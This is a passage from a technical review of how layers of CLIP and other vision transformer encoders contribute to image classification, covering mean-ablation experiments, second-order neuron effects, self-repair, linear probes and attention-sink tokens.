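Even if the data are responsible, there are two possible reasons. ImageNet is much smaller and narrower than the other two collections, which might lead a model to repeat the same features in many layers. Or accuracy might decline gradually because the test images resemble the training images. Repeating the ablation on satellite images, with a classifier fitted to them, would help distinguish between these explanations. If DeiT then lost its accuracy as quickly as CLIP, the match between training and test images would be the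 more likely reason.

The classifier could also produce different curves for encoders whose layers contribute in the same proportions. Mean-ablation keeps each term's mean, which may favour some classes. Suppose two encoders differ only in these means. In both, the early layers' deviations from their means add 0.3 to the correct class's lead over a rival, and the late layers' deviations add 0.7.

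| | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers' deviation | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Late layers' deviation | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Constant part | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Lead without ablation | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Lead with late layers ablated | −0.1, wrong | 0.2, right |

CLIP may resemble encoder A, because its class vectors come from a text encoder and nothing in zero-shot classification evens out the classes' average scores. DeiT, Swin and MaxViT learned their classifiers on ImageNet, where training penalises a constant advantage for the wrong class, so they may resemble encoder B.

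Neither DINO nor DINOv2 learns class names during training, so each needs a classifier fitted afterwards. The description of the experiment doesn't specify which kind was used. If both models used the same kind, the choice of classifier can't easily explain the difference between them. Fitting one type of classifier to all six encoders before ablating them would rule out classifier type as an explanation.

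"Redundantly" is also a stronger claim than the curves support. Accuracy would also decline gradually if each layer supplied a different part of the information. MaxViT's flat start could mean that earlier layers duplicate what its last layers write, or that the last layers write little about the class. An upward ablation would separate these cases. If the last layers could classify images on their own, they would hold information that earlier layers also supply.

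Balasubramanian and colleagues also report some separate evidence of duplication. They trained a linear map from each component of DeiT into CLIP's shared space, then searched for images matching "forest" and "beach" using sums of three components at a time. Many of these sums retrieved suitable images without the other components. However, the maps are only approximate. On average, 18.5% of the descriptions chosen for a DeiT component after mapping exactly matched those chosen with DeiT's own classifier, compared with 8% when all components shared one map.

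Their test on Waterbirds fits the ImageNet explanation less well. They mean-ablated the ten most location-specific components in each encoder, and the share of errors in the worst group fell as follows.

| Encoder | Worst-group error before (%) | After (%) | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 49.3 | 25.6 | 48% |
| DINOv2 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 33% |
| DINO | 20.0 | 8.9 | 56% |
| DeiT | 26.7 | 18.5 | 31% |
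| Swin | 16.6 | 12.9 | 22% |
| MaxViT | 22.3 | 18.6 | 17% |

Removing ten components helped DINO slightly more than CLIP, which would not be expected if ImageNet training spread all kinds of information over many components. It helped Swin and MaxViT least, but the analysis divided their late layers into 134 and 156 components, compared with 65 for DINO, so ten are a smaller share. The test concerns backgrounds rather than object classes, but it suggests that architecture affects how widely an encoder spreads information.

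### What the attention heads contribute on their own

Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, separated attention terms from MLP terms in several encoders. They kept only the attention heads' terms and set everything else in the sum to zero. They also tried keeping 5% of the heads, about 19 of 384, chosen either at random or by how strongly each head's output correlated with the full output.

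The table gives average accuracy in per cent over ten datasets, including ones of cars, textures, satellite images and handwritten digits. OpenCLIP-L and BLIP-L, another image-text model, classified images using class names. DINOv2-L and ViT-L, a vision transformer trained with labels, have no text encoder, so the team represented each class by the average of its training images' representations.

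| Encoder | All terms | All heads only | 5% of heads, most correlated | 5% of heads, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP-L | 70 | 62 | 71 | 33 |
| BLIP-L | 59 | 53 | 58 | 28 |
| DINOv2-L | 63 | 62 | 58 | 23 |
| ViT-L | 58 | 62 | 51 | 32 |

The heads alone retain most of the accuracy in all four encoders, and ViT-L is more accurate without its other terms. This makes it less likely that MLP terms explain the gradual decline in DeiT, which, like ViT-L, learned from labels. The evidence is indirect because ViT-L is larger than DeiT, and the experiment used different datasets and replaced terms with zeros instead of means.

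ViT-L and DINOv2-L are useful to compare because they had the same kind of classifier. A random 5% of heads kept 55% of ViT-L's accuracy but only 37% of DINOv2-L's. Information seems to be more widely spread in ViT-L, in line with the difference between DeiT and DINOv2 in the six-encoder experiment. But about half of the gap between these averages comes from two datasets, one of satellite images and one of handwritten digits. The random heads also came from all layers, so the result doesn't show how much the early layers contribute.

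Basile and colleagues report a different quantity for each layer, the number of dimensions in which the heads' outputs vary. Across five large encoders, the most important direction accounts for 39% to 66% of the variation in an average head's output in the first layer, but only 8% to 14% in the last. The five are the encoders in the table and OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L.

A head that varies mainly in one direction can sort images along one scale, such as brightness, but that helps little in separating 1,000 classes. The profile may help explain why the first layers contributed little directly in all six encoders of the downward ablation. It can't replace an ablation, because we can't tell from the number of dimensions how large the contributions are or whether the classifier uses them.

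### SigLIP 2: pooling after the last layer

SigLIP 2, a family of image-text encoders released by Google in 2025, has no class token in its stack of layers. According to *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026), it instead produces an image embedding using one extra attention layer, applied after the last layer of the stack and a normalisation. This extra layer uses a learned vector called the probe as its query and takes weighted averages of the patch tokens. A small MLP processes the result.

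Let $p_i$ be the final normalised token of patch $i$, $a_i^h$ the weight that head $h$ of the pooling layer gives it, and $W^h$ that head's linear map. Leaving out bias vectors, the embedding is

$$M(I)=u+\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(u)),\qquad u=\sum_{h}\sum_{i}a_i^h\,W^h p_i.$$

No earlier layer can write to $u$ directly, because $u$ doesn't exist until the pooling layer computes it. In this sense SigLIP 2 aggregates late by design, and applying the CLIP experiment's ablation to all layers before the pooling layer would be meaningless.

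One can still ask which layers wrote the content that the pooling layer collects. Each final patch token is the sum of its starting value and the outputs of all layers. If we hold the attention weights and the normalisation before pooling fixed, $u$ splits into one term per layer. The term of attention layer $l$ is

$$u_l=\sum_h\sum_i a_i^h\,W^h\big(g_i\odot[\mathrm{MSA}^{l}]_i\big),$$

where $g_i$ is the fixed scale of the normalisation for patch $i$. The part that the normalisation subtracts needs sharing out among the terms, as in CLIP.

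The ablation would replace the chosen $u_l$ with their averages over many images, pass the new $u$ through the pooling layer's MLP, and classify the resulting embeddings. Three details differ from CLIP:

- The starting values of the patch tokens depend on the image, so they need a term of their own that researchers can ablate.
- The last MLP is nonlinear, so the encoder has to recompute it for each ablation, and the layers' effects on the final scores no longer simply add up.
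- The averages should come from the pooled terms $u_l$. If we instead averaged each patch's layer output and then applied the current image's attention weights, the result would still vary with where the probe had attended in that image.

The results would not be directly comparable with the CLIP curves either because, as in Swin and MaxViT, anything an early layer writes into a patch token would count as that layer's own contribution. A fair comparison would require tracing CLIP's late attention terms back to the layers that wrote their content.

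Baniecki and colleagues adapted three heatmap methods to SigLIP 2. In one, the probe plays the role that the class token plays in CLIP. These methods measure the importance of image patches, not the contribution of each layer, which the layer ablation would measure.

### CLIP models with a convolutional encoder

OpenAI's original CLIP models also include ResNets, convolutional networks in which each block adds its output to its input. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, explain why the ablation doesn't carry over to them. These models have only one attention layer, at the end. It receives the grid of vectors from the last convolutional block plus one token, the average of those vectors. The layer's output at that token is the image embedding.

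This token serves as the class token but is created only after the last convolutional layer. The architecture therefore forces one attention layer to do all the aggregation, whatever the model learns. Bu and Gandelsman report 70.7% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet for one such model, RN50x16, so an encoder can classify well even if it aggregates information in a single step at the end.

The sum does not extend to the earlier convolutional layers because a ReLU follows each addition and sets negative numbers to zero. If a block receives 3 and adds −5, the sum is −2 and the ReLU outputs 0. Applying the ReLU to 3 and −5 separately gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3.

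If we fixed which entries each ReLU sets to zero, much as Gandelsman and colleagues fix the normalisation in the vision transformers, the output would again split into terms. However, each early layer's term would pass through every later ReLU, and which entries survive depends on what the later layers computed. An early layer's term could therefore contain a lot of information that the layer never had. The fixed normalisation in CLIP's vision transformers introduces only two numbers per image that depend on later layers.

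Bu and Gandelsman instead split the attention layer's output into one term for each pair of neuron and head. A "neuron" here is one channel of the last convolutional block, and each of its activations passes through every head. The researchers estimated each term's mean from 1,000 ImageNet images and ranked the pairs by the size of their largest contributions. Mean-ablating the bottom 80% of pairs lowered accuracy by only about 5%.

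The experiment shows that a fixed minority of pairs accounts for most of the effect. But all the neurons are in the same block, so the experiment can't compare layers at different depths. In a ResNet, one could make that comparison by replacing a block's output with its mean during the forward pass, but this would measure direct and indirect effects together.

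## Do the early and middle layers matter even though their direct effect is small?

The early and middle layers matter because they build the patch tokens, which late attention heads mainly copy from. Disturbing these layers while CLIP's encoder is running can lower accuracy by ten points or more, even in cases where changing their direct contributions to the final sum lowers it only slightly.

### Three places to replace a layer's output

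A researcher who wants to replace the output of attention layer 5 in ViT-L-14 with its average can do so in three places:

- In the final sum, after the encoder has finished. Only the term $c_5(I)$ changes, so this measures the layer's direct effect.
- At the class token, while the encoder is running. Later layers then work with an altered class token, which changes their queries and whatever they copy from the class token itself. The 256 patch tokens still receive layer 5's original updates.
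- At all tokens, while the encoder is running. Later heads now also copy from altered patch tokens, so this measures the direct and indirect effects together.

A small example shows how far the results can differ. Suppose an encoder has a class token, one patch token, an early layer and a late attention head. Both tokens start at (0, 0). For a dog image, the early layer adds (1, 0) to the patch token and (0.1, 0) to the class token. For a cat image, it adds (0, 1) to the patch token and (0, 0.1) to the class token. The late head gives the patch token a weight of 0.8 and the class token a weight of 0.2, and adds the weighted average to the class token. The table shows the effect on the dog image of replacing the early layer's output with its mean over the two images.

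| Where the replacement happens | Early layer's term | Late head's term | Final class token | Lead of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | (0.1, 0) | (0.82, 0) | (0.92, 0) | 0.92 |
| Final sum | (0.05, 0.05) | (0.82, 0) | (0.87, 0.05) | 0.82 |
| Class token, during the run | (0.05, 0.05) | (0.81, 0.01) | (0.86, 0.06) | 0.80 |
| All tokens, during the run | (0.05, 0.05) | (0.41, 0.41) | (0.46, 0.46) | 0 |

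All of the model's information about the image comes from the early layer, but only replacing that layer's contribution at all tokens shows this. The other two replacements leave the patch token unchanged, so the late head still copies the information from it.

In a real encoder, replacing the output at the class token can also change the patch tokens, because they attend to the class token in later layers. They probably get little important information from it. *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (2023) found that, in vision transformers trained on labels, cutting the attention between the patch tokens and the class token didn't change how often the right class could be identified from the patch tokens.

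### How early layers reach the class token

The mechanism follows from the formula for an attention layer's term. A patch token entering layer $l$ is the sum of its starting value and everything earlier layers have added to it. Putting that sum into the formula, and leaving out the layer normalization, gives

$$c_l(I)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=0}^{N}\alpha_i^{l,h}\,P\,W_{VO}^{l,h}\Big(z_i^{0}+\sum_{k=0}^{l-1}\big([\mathrm{MSA}^{k}]_i+[\mathrm{MLP}^{k}]_i\big)\Big).$$

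For layer 20 of ViT-L-14, the bracket contains the outputs of 40 earlier layers at each token. When Gandelsman and colleagues ablated attention layers 0 to 19 in the final sum, all these outputs stayed in the bracket. The earlier layers also help determine the attention weights $\alpha_i^{l,h}$, because the queries and keys are computed from tokens those layers have updated.

*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that late heads in CLIP move information from patches to the class token. The paper studies typographic attacks, in which someone writes a misleading word on an image. It identifies heads that attend strongly to the written word, all in the second half of the layers, and varies the share of attention these heads give to the class token itself. As the heads attended more to the class token, and so less to the patches, the written word misled the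 model less often.

The patch tokens also have useful information before the class token does. In the middle layers of CLIP's ViT-L-14, simple classifiers do better on ordinary patch tokens than on the class token, according to *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025).

### Replacements at the class token in CLIP

Hufe and colleagues come closest to replacing an attention layer's output at the class token. While the encoder runs, they set the output of selected heads at the class token to zero and leave the same heads' updates to the patch tokens unchanged. They ablated at most 10.1% of the heads in five OpenCLIP models, ranging from ViT-B to ViT-bigG. Accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, fell by less than one point, and accuracy on a version with misleading words in the images rose by up to 22 points.

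The small loss is weak evidence about the layers in general, because the procedure adds heads one at a time, starting with those that attend most to written text, and stops before the loss on ordinary images reaches one point. The result also mostly concerns late heads. Replacing the output of whole early attention layers at the class token would show whether later heads' attention depends on information those layers add to the token.

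A milder method leaves the head active but moves its attention from the patches to the class token. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) did this with text-related heads in five CLIP models in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, and lost at most about 1% accuracy on ordinary images. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* uses the same reweighting for classification. For models that combine an image encoder with a language model, it zeroes the heads' output at the patch tokens, because such models usually use the patch tokens and ignore the class token.

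### Disturbing MLP layers at the class token or the patches

The clearest comparison between class token and patch tokens comes from an experiment on MLP layers. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained a simpler network to imitate the MLP layers of 12-layer CLIP models. They then ran the models with the imitations replacing the real layers at the class token only, the patch tokens only, or all tokens.

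For ViT-B-32 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the best imitation variant reproduced about 91% of the variance in the MLP outputs. The table gives that variant's zero-shot accuracy in per cent. The unaltered model scores 61.65%.

| MLP layers replaced | At the class token only | At the patch tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| 10–11 | 61.39 | 61.25 |
| 7–11 | 61.86 | 61.69 |
| 3–11 | 61.69 | 54.20 |
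| 0–11 | 61.74 | 51.12 |

Replacing all 12 MLP layers at the class token does not lower accuracy. At the patch tokens, replacing layers 7 to 11 is also harmless, but extending the replacement back to layer 3 lowers accuracy by 7.5 points, and extending it to layer 0 lowers it by 3 more. So the early and middle MLP layers affect the classification mainly through what they add to the patch tokens.

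Part of the accuracy loss comes from errors building up across layers. An imitation in layer 3 slightly changes the input of every later imitation, and the researchers trained all of them on undisturbed inputs. Errors can also occur at 49 patch tokens, compared with only one class token. The size of the loss also varies by model. With the same variant on ImageNet-100, replacing all 12 layers at the patch tokens lowered accuracy from 80.42% to 68.74% in ViT-B-32, but only from 84.34% to 81.40% in ViT-B-16.

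In the study, replacing only layer 11 at the patch tokens left ViT-B-32's accuracy on CIFAR-100 at exactly 61.65% in all three variants. This serves as a check on the architecture, because the last block's updates to the patch tokens can't reach the embedding and so shouldn't change accuracy.

The same study also shows that accuracy can barely change even when many predictions do. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-100, replacing all MLP layers at the class token changed the predicted class for 10.4% of the images but changed accuracy by only 0.07 points, because gains and losses in correct predictions almost cancelled out.

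### Second-order effects: from a neuron through one attention layer

Gandelsman and colleagues (2024) measured the second-order effects of neurons, the part of the indirect effect that passes through just one later attention layer.

Let $p_i^{l,n}(I)$ be the activation of neuron $n$ in MLP layer $l$ at token $i$. The neuron writes in one fixed direction, $w^{l,n}$, so it adds $p_i^{l,n}(I)\,w^{l,n}$ to the token. A later head gives that token the weight $\alpha_i^{l',h}(I)$, applies its linear map and adds the result to the class token. Summing over all later heads and all tokens gives the second-order effect:

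$$\phi_n^{l}(I)=\sum_{l'=l+1}^{L-1}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=0}^{N}\Big(p_i^{l,n}(I)\,\alpha_i^{l',h}(I)\Big)\Big(P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w^{l,n}\Big)$$

The first bracket is a number that depends on the image, and the second is a vector that is the same for every image. For example, if a neuron has activation 2 on a patch showing snow and 0 elsewhere, and a head gives that patch a weight of 0.5, then the neuron adds 1 times its fixed vector for that head to the embedding. (The experiments also account for layer normalization, which makes the vectors differ slightly between images.)

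To find out which layers matter, the team replaced the second-order effects of all neurons in one MLP layer with their averages and measured ImageNet accuracy. In OpenAI's ViT-B-32, accuracy fell most when this was done to MLP layers 8 to 10. These come just before attention layers 9 to 11, which have the largest direct effects. MLP layer 11 has no second-order effect because no attention layer follows it. In a ViT-L-14 trained on LAION data, the largest drop was smaller and the effect was spread over more layers.

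Individual neurons are specialised. Each has a significant second-order effect on fewer than 2% of images, and a single direction in the shared space can approximate that effect. The descriptions found for one neuron in layer 9 include "falling snowflakes", while those for another neuron include both limousines and yachts. The MLP layers, whose direct effect the 2023 paper called negligible, therefore pass quite specific content to the late heads.

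The early MLP layers may still matter despite their low scores. A second-order path can pass through only one attention layer and no other MLP layer. If layer 2 detects fur, layer 7 uses this to detect a dog, and a head in layer 10 copies the result, the calculation credits layer 7 but not layer 2. The paper also leaves out changes to the attention weights. In the experiment by Chatzoudis and colleagues, errors at the patch tokens in the early MLP layers lowered accuracy, so the longer paths probably matter.

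### Why removing less lowers accuracy more

For MLP layer 9 of ViT-B-32, Gandelsman and colleagues compared the second-order ablation with mean-ablating the layer at all tokens during the forward pass. The mean-ablation should remove more of the layer's effect because it cuts off every path from the layer to the output.

| Ablation of MLP layer 9 | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | about 63 |
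| All tokens, during the run | 52.3 |
| Second-order effects only | 29.6 |

The paper shows the unablated accuracy only in a plot, so the table uses 63%, the figure usually reported in evaluations of this OpenAI model. Relative to that figure, the ablation at all tokens lowers accuracy by about 11 points. In ViT-B-16, replacing the terms of all 12 MLP layers in the final sum lowered accuracy by just over 3 points. The models differ, but a middle-to-late MLP layer clearly contributes much more to the classification than its direct effect suggests.

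Surprisingly, removing only the second-order effects causes a drop of about 34 points, three times as large. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the gap to self-repair, in which later components partly compensate for an ablation. The second-order ablation changes only the final sum, so later layers can't compensate for it.

Self-repair can work in two ways, which imply different things about how important layer 9 is. Suppose the layer's second-order effects add 3 to the correct class's lead, so removing them from the final sum lowers the lead by 3. If ablating the layer during the run lowers the lead by only 1, later layers must have made up the other 2.

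The later layers may contain a backup that becomes active only when layer 9's contribution is missing. In that case, the figure of 3 describes the layer's normal role well, and the ablation during the run understates it. Alternatively, a later MLP layer may routinely cancel 2 of the 3 points, so that layer 9's net contribution is only 1. When layer 9 is ablated during the run, the MLP layer has nothing to cancel. The 29.6% would then exaggerate layer 9's importance, because the second-order ablation removes its contribution but keeps the later layer's correction to it.

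### How good is the evidence for self-repair?

For CLIP, the evidence is indirect. Gandelsman and colleagues cite *The Hydra Effect* for the idea and treat their own accuracy gap as an example of it, but they don't report whether the later layers' terms change after the ablation.

In language models, self-repair is well documented but only partial. *The Hydra Effect* found both backup and reduced cancelling after ablating whole attention layers. This response grew with the ablated layer's direct effect, but from layer 14 on it never made up for the whole loss. Ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, and one would expect the same pattern in CLIP. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the work to single heads and a much wider range of text. It found self-repair in several models, but the repair was imperfect and noisy, and its amount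 differed between heads.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) criticizes how researchers have identified self-repair. They usually ablate a component and then look for later components whose output changes. The measure they use becomes less accurate further from the output, and the paper says this is why all known compensating components are in late layers. It also treats zero, mean and resample ablation as different doses of one intervention, so the apparent amount of repair may depend on which one is used.

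The closest evidence from image models concerns MambaVision, which combines attention with layers of another type. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared ablating blocks with making random changes of the same size in the same place. The model's compensation depended on what the ablated block had computed, not just on the size of the change. This makes self-repair in CLIP more plausible, but MambaVision is a different architecture.

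One more measurement could test for self-repair in CLIP. After ablating MLP layer 9 during the run, one would compare the terms of the attention and MLP layers in blocks 10 and 11 with those from the undisturbed run. If self-repair explains the gap, these terms should favour the correct class more after the ablation. Listing them separately would also show whether attention heads are acting as backups or MLP layers are cancelling less.

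### Weakening attention heads at all tokens

*Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* provides the broadest data on attention heads. Its Attention Ablation Technique acts on all tokens while the model runs. In a chosen head, it multiplies every attention weight on a patch token by 0.1 and then rescales the weights to sum to 1, which shifts attention from the patches to the class token.

This weakens a head more if the head already gave more of its attention to the class token. The patches' share of the attention falls from 50% to 9% if the class token had half, and from 90% to 47% if it had 10%. The patches keep 95% in a head that spreads its attention evenly over 196 patches and the class token, so "ablated" is too strong a word for some of these heads.

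The study first weakened each of the 144 heads of a ViT-B Chinese-CLIP model separately. The model was trained on about 200 million Chinese image-text pairs, and the task was to find the image that matches a caption. Mean recall was 79.9% for the unchanged model and rose to between 80.7% and 81.1% for the five heads where weakening helped most. All five were in layers 9 to 11.

The harmful removals are more informative about the early layers. Removing single heads in layers 11, 8 and 3 causes the three largest drops, to a mean recall of 76.2%, 76.6% and 77.2% respectively. Twelve heads each lower recall by more than half a point when removed. Seven are in layer 11, one is in layer 8, and four are in layers 2 to 5. Most early heads are dispensable on their own, but a few are among the most important in the model. The layer 3 head's large effect would be hard to explain if the model relied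 only on what late heads add. That head probably acts through the patch tokens, although nobody seems to have measured direct effects in this model.

The researchers then used a genetic algorithm to find sets of heads to weaken together. It tried many combinations on about 1,000 image-text pairs and kept those that best separated the right pairs from similar wrong ones. For the ImageNet test, they repeated the search with the text of some pairs written in the style of the class templates. The table shows the results for OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-2B.

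| Model | Share of heads weakened | ImageNet accuracy before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 31% | 68.12 | 69.17 |
| ViT-L | 34% | 72.62 | 74.11 |
| ViT-H | 40% | 76.17 | 77.28 |

The shares are averages over three searches and may differ slightly from those in the ImageNet runs. In these CLIP models, the search removed more heads from the shallow and deep layers than from the middle ones, while in Chinese-CLIP the removed heads were spread more evenly.

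This pattern fits the idea that the middle layers do necessary work on the patch tokens. It also shows that many late heads are dispensable, although late layers have the largest direct effects. Because the algorithm chose heads whose weakening helps, the result doesn't show that a third of all heads do nothing useful, and weakening a random third would probably do harm. The method also keeps the few early heads that matter most, so we can't infer from it what would happen if all the early attention layers stopped working.

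*LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) blocked attention across whole layers of an image encoder, starting with the last 6 and eventually including all 24. However, it measured how well LLaVA, a language model that takes the encoder's output as input, could identify parts of objects. The more encoder layers the researchers blocked, the later information about these parts appeared in the language model, but the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA could still recover it. In CLIP's zero-shot classification, no language model follows the encoder to make up for the loss.

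### Cross-layer transcoders

Chatzoudis and colleagues also used their imitation network to study which layers form the last layer's output. They report that the class token draws on layers throughout the encoder, including early ones, which seems to contradict late aggregation.

Their network is a cross-layer transcoder. At each layer $i$, it turns the input of the MLP layer into a long list of features $z_i$, most of them zero. It then predicts the output of MLP layer $j$ from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

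$$\hat{y}_j=\sum_{i=0}^{j}z_i\,A_{ij}$$

The matrices $A_{ij}$ are learned, and $z_iA_{ij}$ is source layer $i$'s contribution to the prediction $\hat{y}_j$. Each source layer's score is the component of its contribution along the prediction, as a fraction of the prediction's length, $\langle z_iA_{ij},\hat{y}_j\rangle/\lVert\hat{y}_j\rVert^2$. The contributions sum to the prediction, so the scores add up to 1. A negative score means that the contribution points against the prediction.

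To test the scores, the team ranked the source layers for the last MLP layer of ViT-B-32 and removed some of their contributions. The table gives zero-shot accuracy (%) for the version that replaces the output at all tokens.

| Contributions kept | ImageNet-100 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original MLP layer | 80.42 | 61.65 |
| All source layers | 80.54 | 61.31 |
| All but the highest-scoring | 74.94 | 59.68 |
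| Only the four highest-scoring | 80.56 | 59.96 |

On ImageNet-100, four source layers work as well as twelve, while removing the top-ranked one lowers performance by 5.6 points. It's a coincidence that this number matches the last four attention layers. The researchers rank the layers separately for every image and don't say which ones usually rank highest. In their plot of average scores for ViT-B-16, several early layers score about as high as the last layer or higher.

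The findings of Chatzoudis and colleagues are consistent with late aggregation because their method splits a different quantity. Gandelsman and colleagues split the class token's final state into the amounts each layer added. Chatzoudis and colleagues split the output of the last MLP layer into amounts predictable from earlier layers, so an early layer can score highly without having added anything to the class token's final state. Their method also has no terms for attention heads, which the paper leaves to future work.

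A learned prediction can also attribute part of the output to the wrong layer. Each layer's input still contains much of what earlier layers added, so features from layer 3 and layer 9 may predict the same part of the output, and training can put the weight on either.

Removing part of one MLP layer caused the loss of 5.6 points, whereas replacing the terms of every MLP layer with their means caused a loss of only one to three points in the 2023 experiments. The loss was probably larger because Chatzoudis and colleagues set the dropped contribution to zero. The MLP terms in CLIP are nearly the same for all images, so the highest-scoring contribution may consist largely of a constant offset, which zeroing also removes. Replacing the contribution with its mean would show how much of the 5.6 points comes from lost information about the image.

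## Do other measurements also show the class token gathering information late?

Most other measurements also show the class token gathering information late, but several show the change near the middle of the network, well before the last four layers. The results differ partly because some measurements track what the class token contains at a given depth, while others track which tokens it attends to or how large each layer's update is.

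### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's internal vectors, here to predict an image's ImageNet class. If a probe does well on the class token after layer 10, a linear map can extract class information from the token at that depth. The probe's accuracy reflects everything that layers 0 to 10 have added to the token's residual stream, while the ablation tests each layer's contribution separately.

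*Artifacts and Attention Sinks* fits two probes at every layer of CLIP's ViT-L-14, one for the class token and one for the average of the ordinary patch tokens. The class token does worse than the patches in the middle layers but overtakes them in the final ones. The paper plots the accuracies as curves but doesn't list the values.

This supports late aggregation without replacing any part of the model, but it doesn't locate aggregation precisely. Averaging more than 200 patch tokens cancels much of the noise in each, which gives the patches an advantage over the class token. The class token could also be less accurate than the patches in layer 12 and still contain most of the information needed for classification. The depth at which the class token's accuracy rises most steeply would locate aggregation better than the point where the curves cross.

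Earlier probes on transformers trained with labels gave different results for the patch tokens. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) trained a separate probe on each token of a ViT-B-32, using ten images per class. Probes on single patch tokens classified images poorly even in the higher layers, probably because each token still mainly described its own part of the image. They did well in a similar model trained to average its patch tokens instead of using a class token. The results for CLIP are consistent with this, since a probe can identify a dog from an average over the whole image even if it can't from most single patches.

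A probe may also find information that the model never uses. CLIP compares its embedding with fixed text vectors, while a probe can use whichever directions work best. *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* describes a test of this on a ViT-B-32 trained with labels. The researchers trained probes for every token position and layer, then removed patch tokens in the order of their probe scores. In some inner layers the probes identified the class more accurately than the model's own class vectors did, but the probe scores didn't predict which tokens mattered for the model's decision.

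### Applying the final classifier to earlier layers

The same study reuses the model's own classifier instead of training new ones. A vision transformer trained with labels ends by multiplying the class token by a matrix $E$ with one row per class. The researchers multiplied every token at every depth by $E$ and checked where the correct class ranked.

After the last layer of ViT-B-32, 60.73% of patch tokens ranked the correct class first. Cutting the attention between the patches and the class token left this share unchanged, while cutting the attention among the patches reduced it to 0.12%, about chance level for 1,000 classes. The patch tokens therefore build up class information by exchanging content with each other, without help from the class token. Late heads can then copy this information into the class token.

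For the class token, this method is close to zero-ablating all later layers. At any depth, the class token is its starting value plus everything the layers have added so far. Apart from the final normalisation, multiplying it by $E$ therefore gives the model's full output with the terms of all later layers set to zero. The method shares the weakness of zero-ablation. If later layers normally add a constant that balances the classes, an intermediate class token can look uninformative just because that constant is missing.

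In the models trained with labels, the correct class rose in the class token's ranking throughout the network, so the class token doesn't seem to gather all its information at the end. The attention layers still had their greatest influence in the last block. The study measured influence by how often a token's top class after a layer matched the top class of that layer's own output, counting patch tokens as well as the class token.

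Zhou, Jiang and Zhu (2026) made a similar measurement on CLIP's patch tokens in *Improving Visual Discriminability of CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation*. They took the patch tokens from each layer of ViT-B-16 and ViT-L-14, mapped them into the shared image-text space with a simplified version of the last layer, and compared them with class names. Accuracy rose substantially over the early layers and only slightly over the later ones. Much of what the last four attention layers copy to the class token thus seems to be in the patch tokens well before those layers copy it.

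### Attention maps change halfway

The class token's attention changes much earlier than its direct contributions do. *HERO* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared the class token's attention maps between layers in two CLIP models, averaging the similarities over the heads. In the 24-layer model, the maps form two groups, layers 0 to 11 and layers 12 to 23, with much less similarity between the groups than within them. In the 12-layer model, the boundary lies between layers 5 and 6.

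Li and colleagues also looked at the attention maps for two photographs in the larger model. In the first few layers, attention is spread out and often falls on textures and backgrounds. It then shifts to the main objects, and around the midpoint it concentrates on a few background patches. It stays there until the final layers, where it becomes slightly less concentrated.

Raghu and colleagues found that the size of the layers' updates to the tokens changes at about the same relative depth. For each token, they divided the length of the vector entering a layer by the length of the vector the layer adds. A ratio of 10 means the added vector is a tenth as long as the existing one. In a ViT-B-16 trained on ImageNet, the class token's ratio is high in the first half of the network and low in the second, while the reverse is true for the patch tokens. Most of the early layers therefore add little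 to the class token relative to what it already contains.

Neither boundary has to match the one from the ablation. A large update counts in the ratio even if it is the same for every image, but mean-ablation leaves such an update unchanged. Attention weights show where a head copies from, but not what it copies or how large the copy is, so two layers with identical attention maps could add very different amounts to the class token.

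The behaviour Li and colleagues describe may explain why the ablation boundary comes eight layers later in ViT-L-14. In the early layers, the class token attends to the right objects, but the patch tokens are still developing. From layer 12 on, the patches contain more class information, but the class token spends most of its attention on a few background tokens. If those tokens have nearly the same content in every image, copying them does little to distinguish one image from another. The class token would not attend to informative patches enough to collect their information until the last layers.

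One could test this explanation with the decomposition into layers, heads and tokens that Gandelsman and colleagues already use. The test would split each attention layer's term into the part copied from those few background tokens and the part copied from all other patches, then measure how much each part varies between images. No one seems to have published such a measurement.

### Abnormal tokens and constant terms

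The background tokens that receive so much attention also have much longer vectors than other patches, and a few very large entries account for most of that length. Papers call them abnormal tokens, massive tokens or attention sinks.

*Artifacts and Attention Sinks* reports that an image typically has two or three abnormal patches in CLIP's ViT-L-14. Attention layers 9 and 10 largely determine which patches become abnormal, and MLP layers 11 and 12 make their entries large. Li and colleagues found the break between the two groups of attention maps at the same point in the network. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) connects the size of the entries to attention. The large entries also appear in the token's key vector, so comparing it with almost any query gives a high score.

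Zhou and colleagues found cosine similarities above 0.98 between abnormal tokens from different positions, layers and images. They conclude that these tokens act mainly as a bias, a constant the network adds regardless of the image.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) supports this with an intervention during the forward pass. It changed the two largest activations in a CLIP ViT-L at the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero significantly lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, but setting them to their means had a negligible effect, so accuracy depends on these values being present but hardly on how they vary between images.

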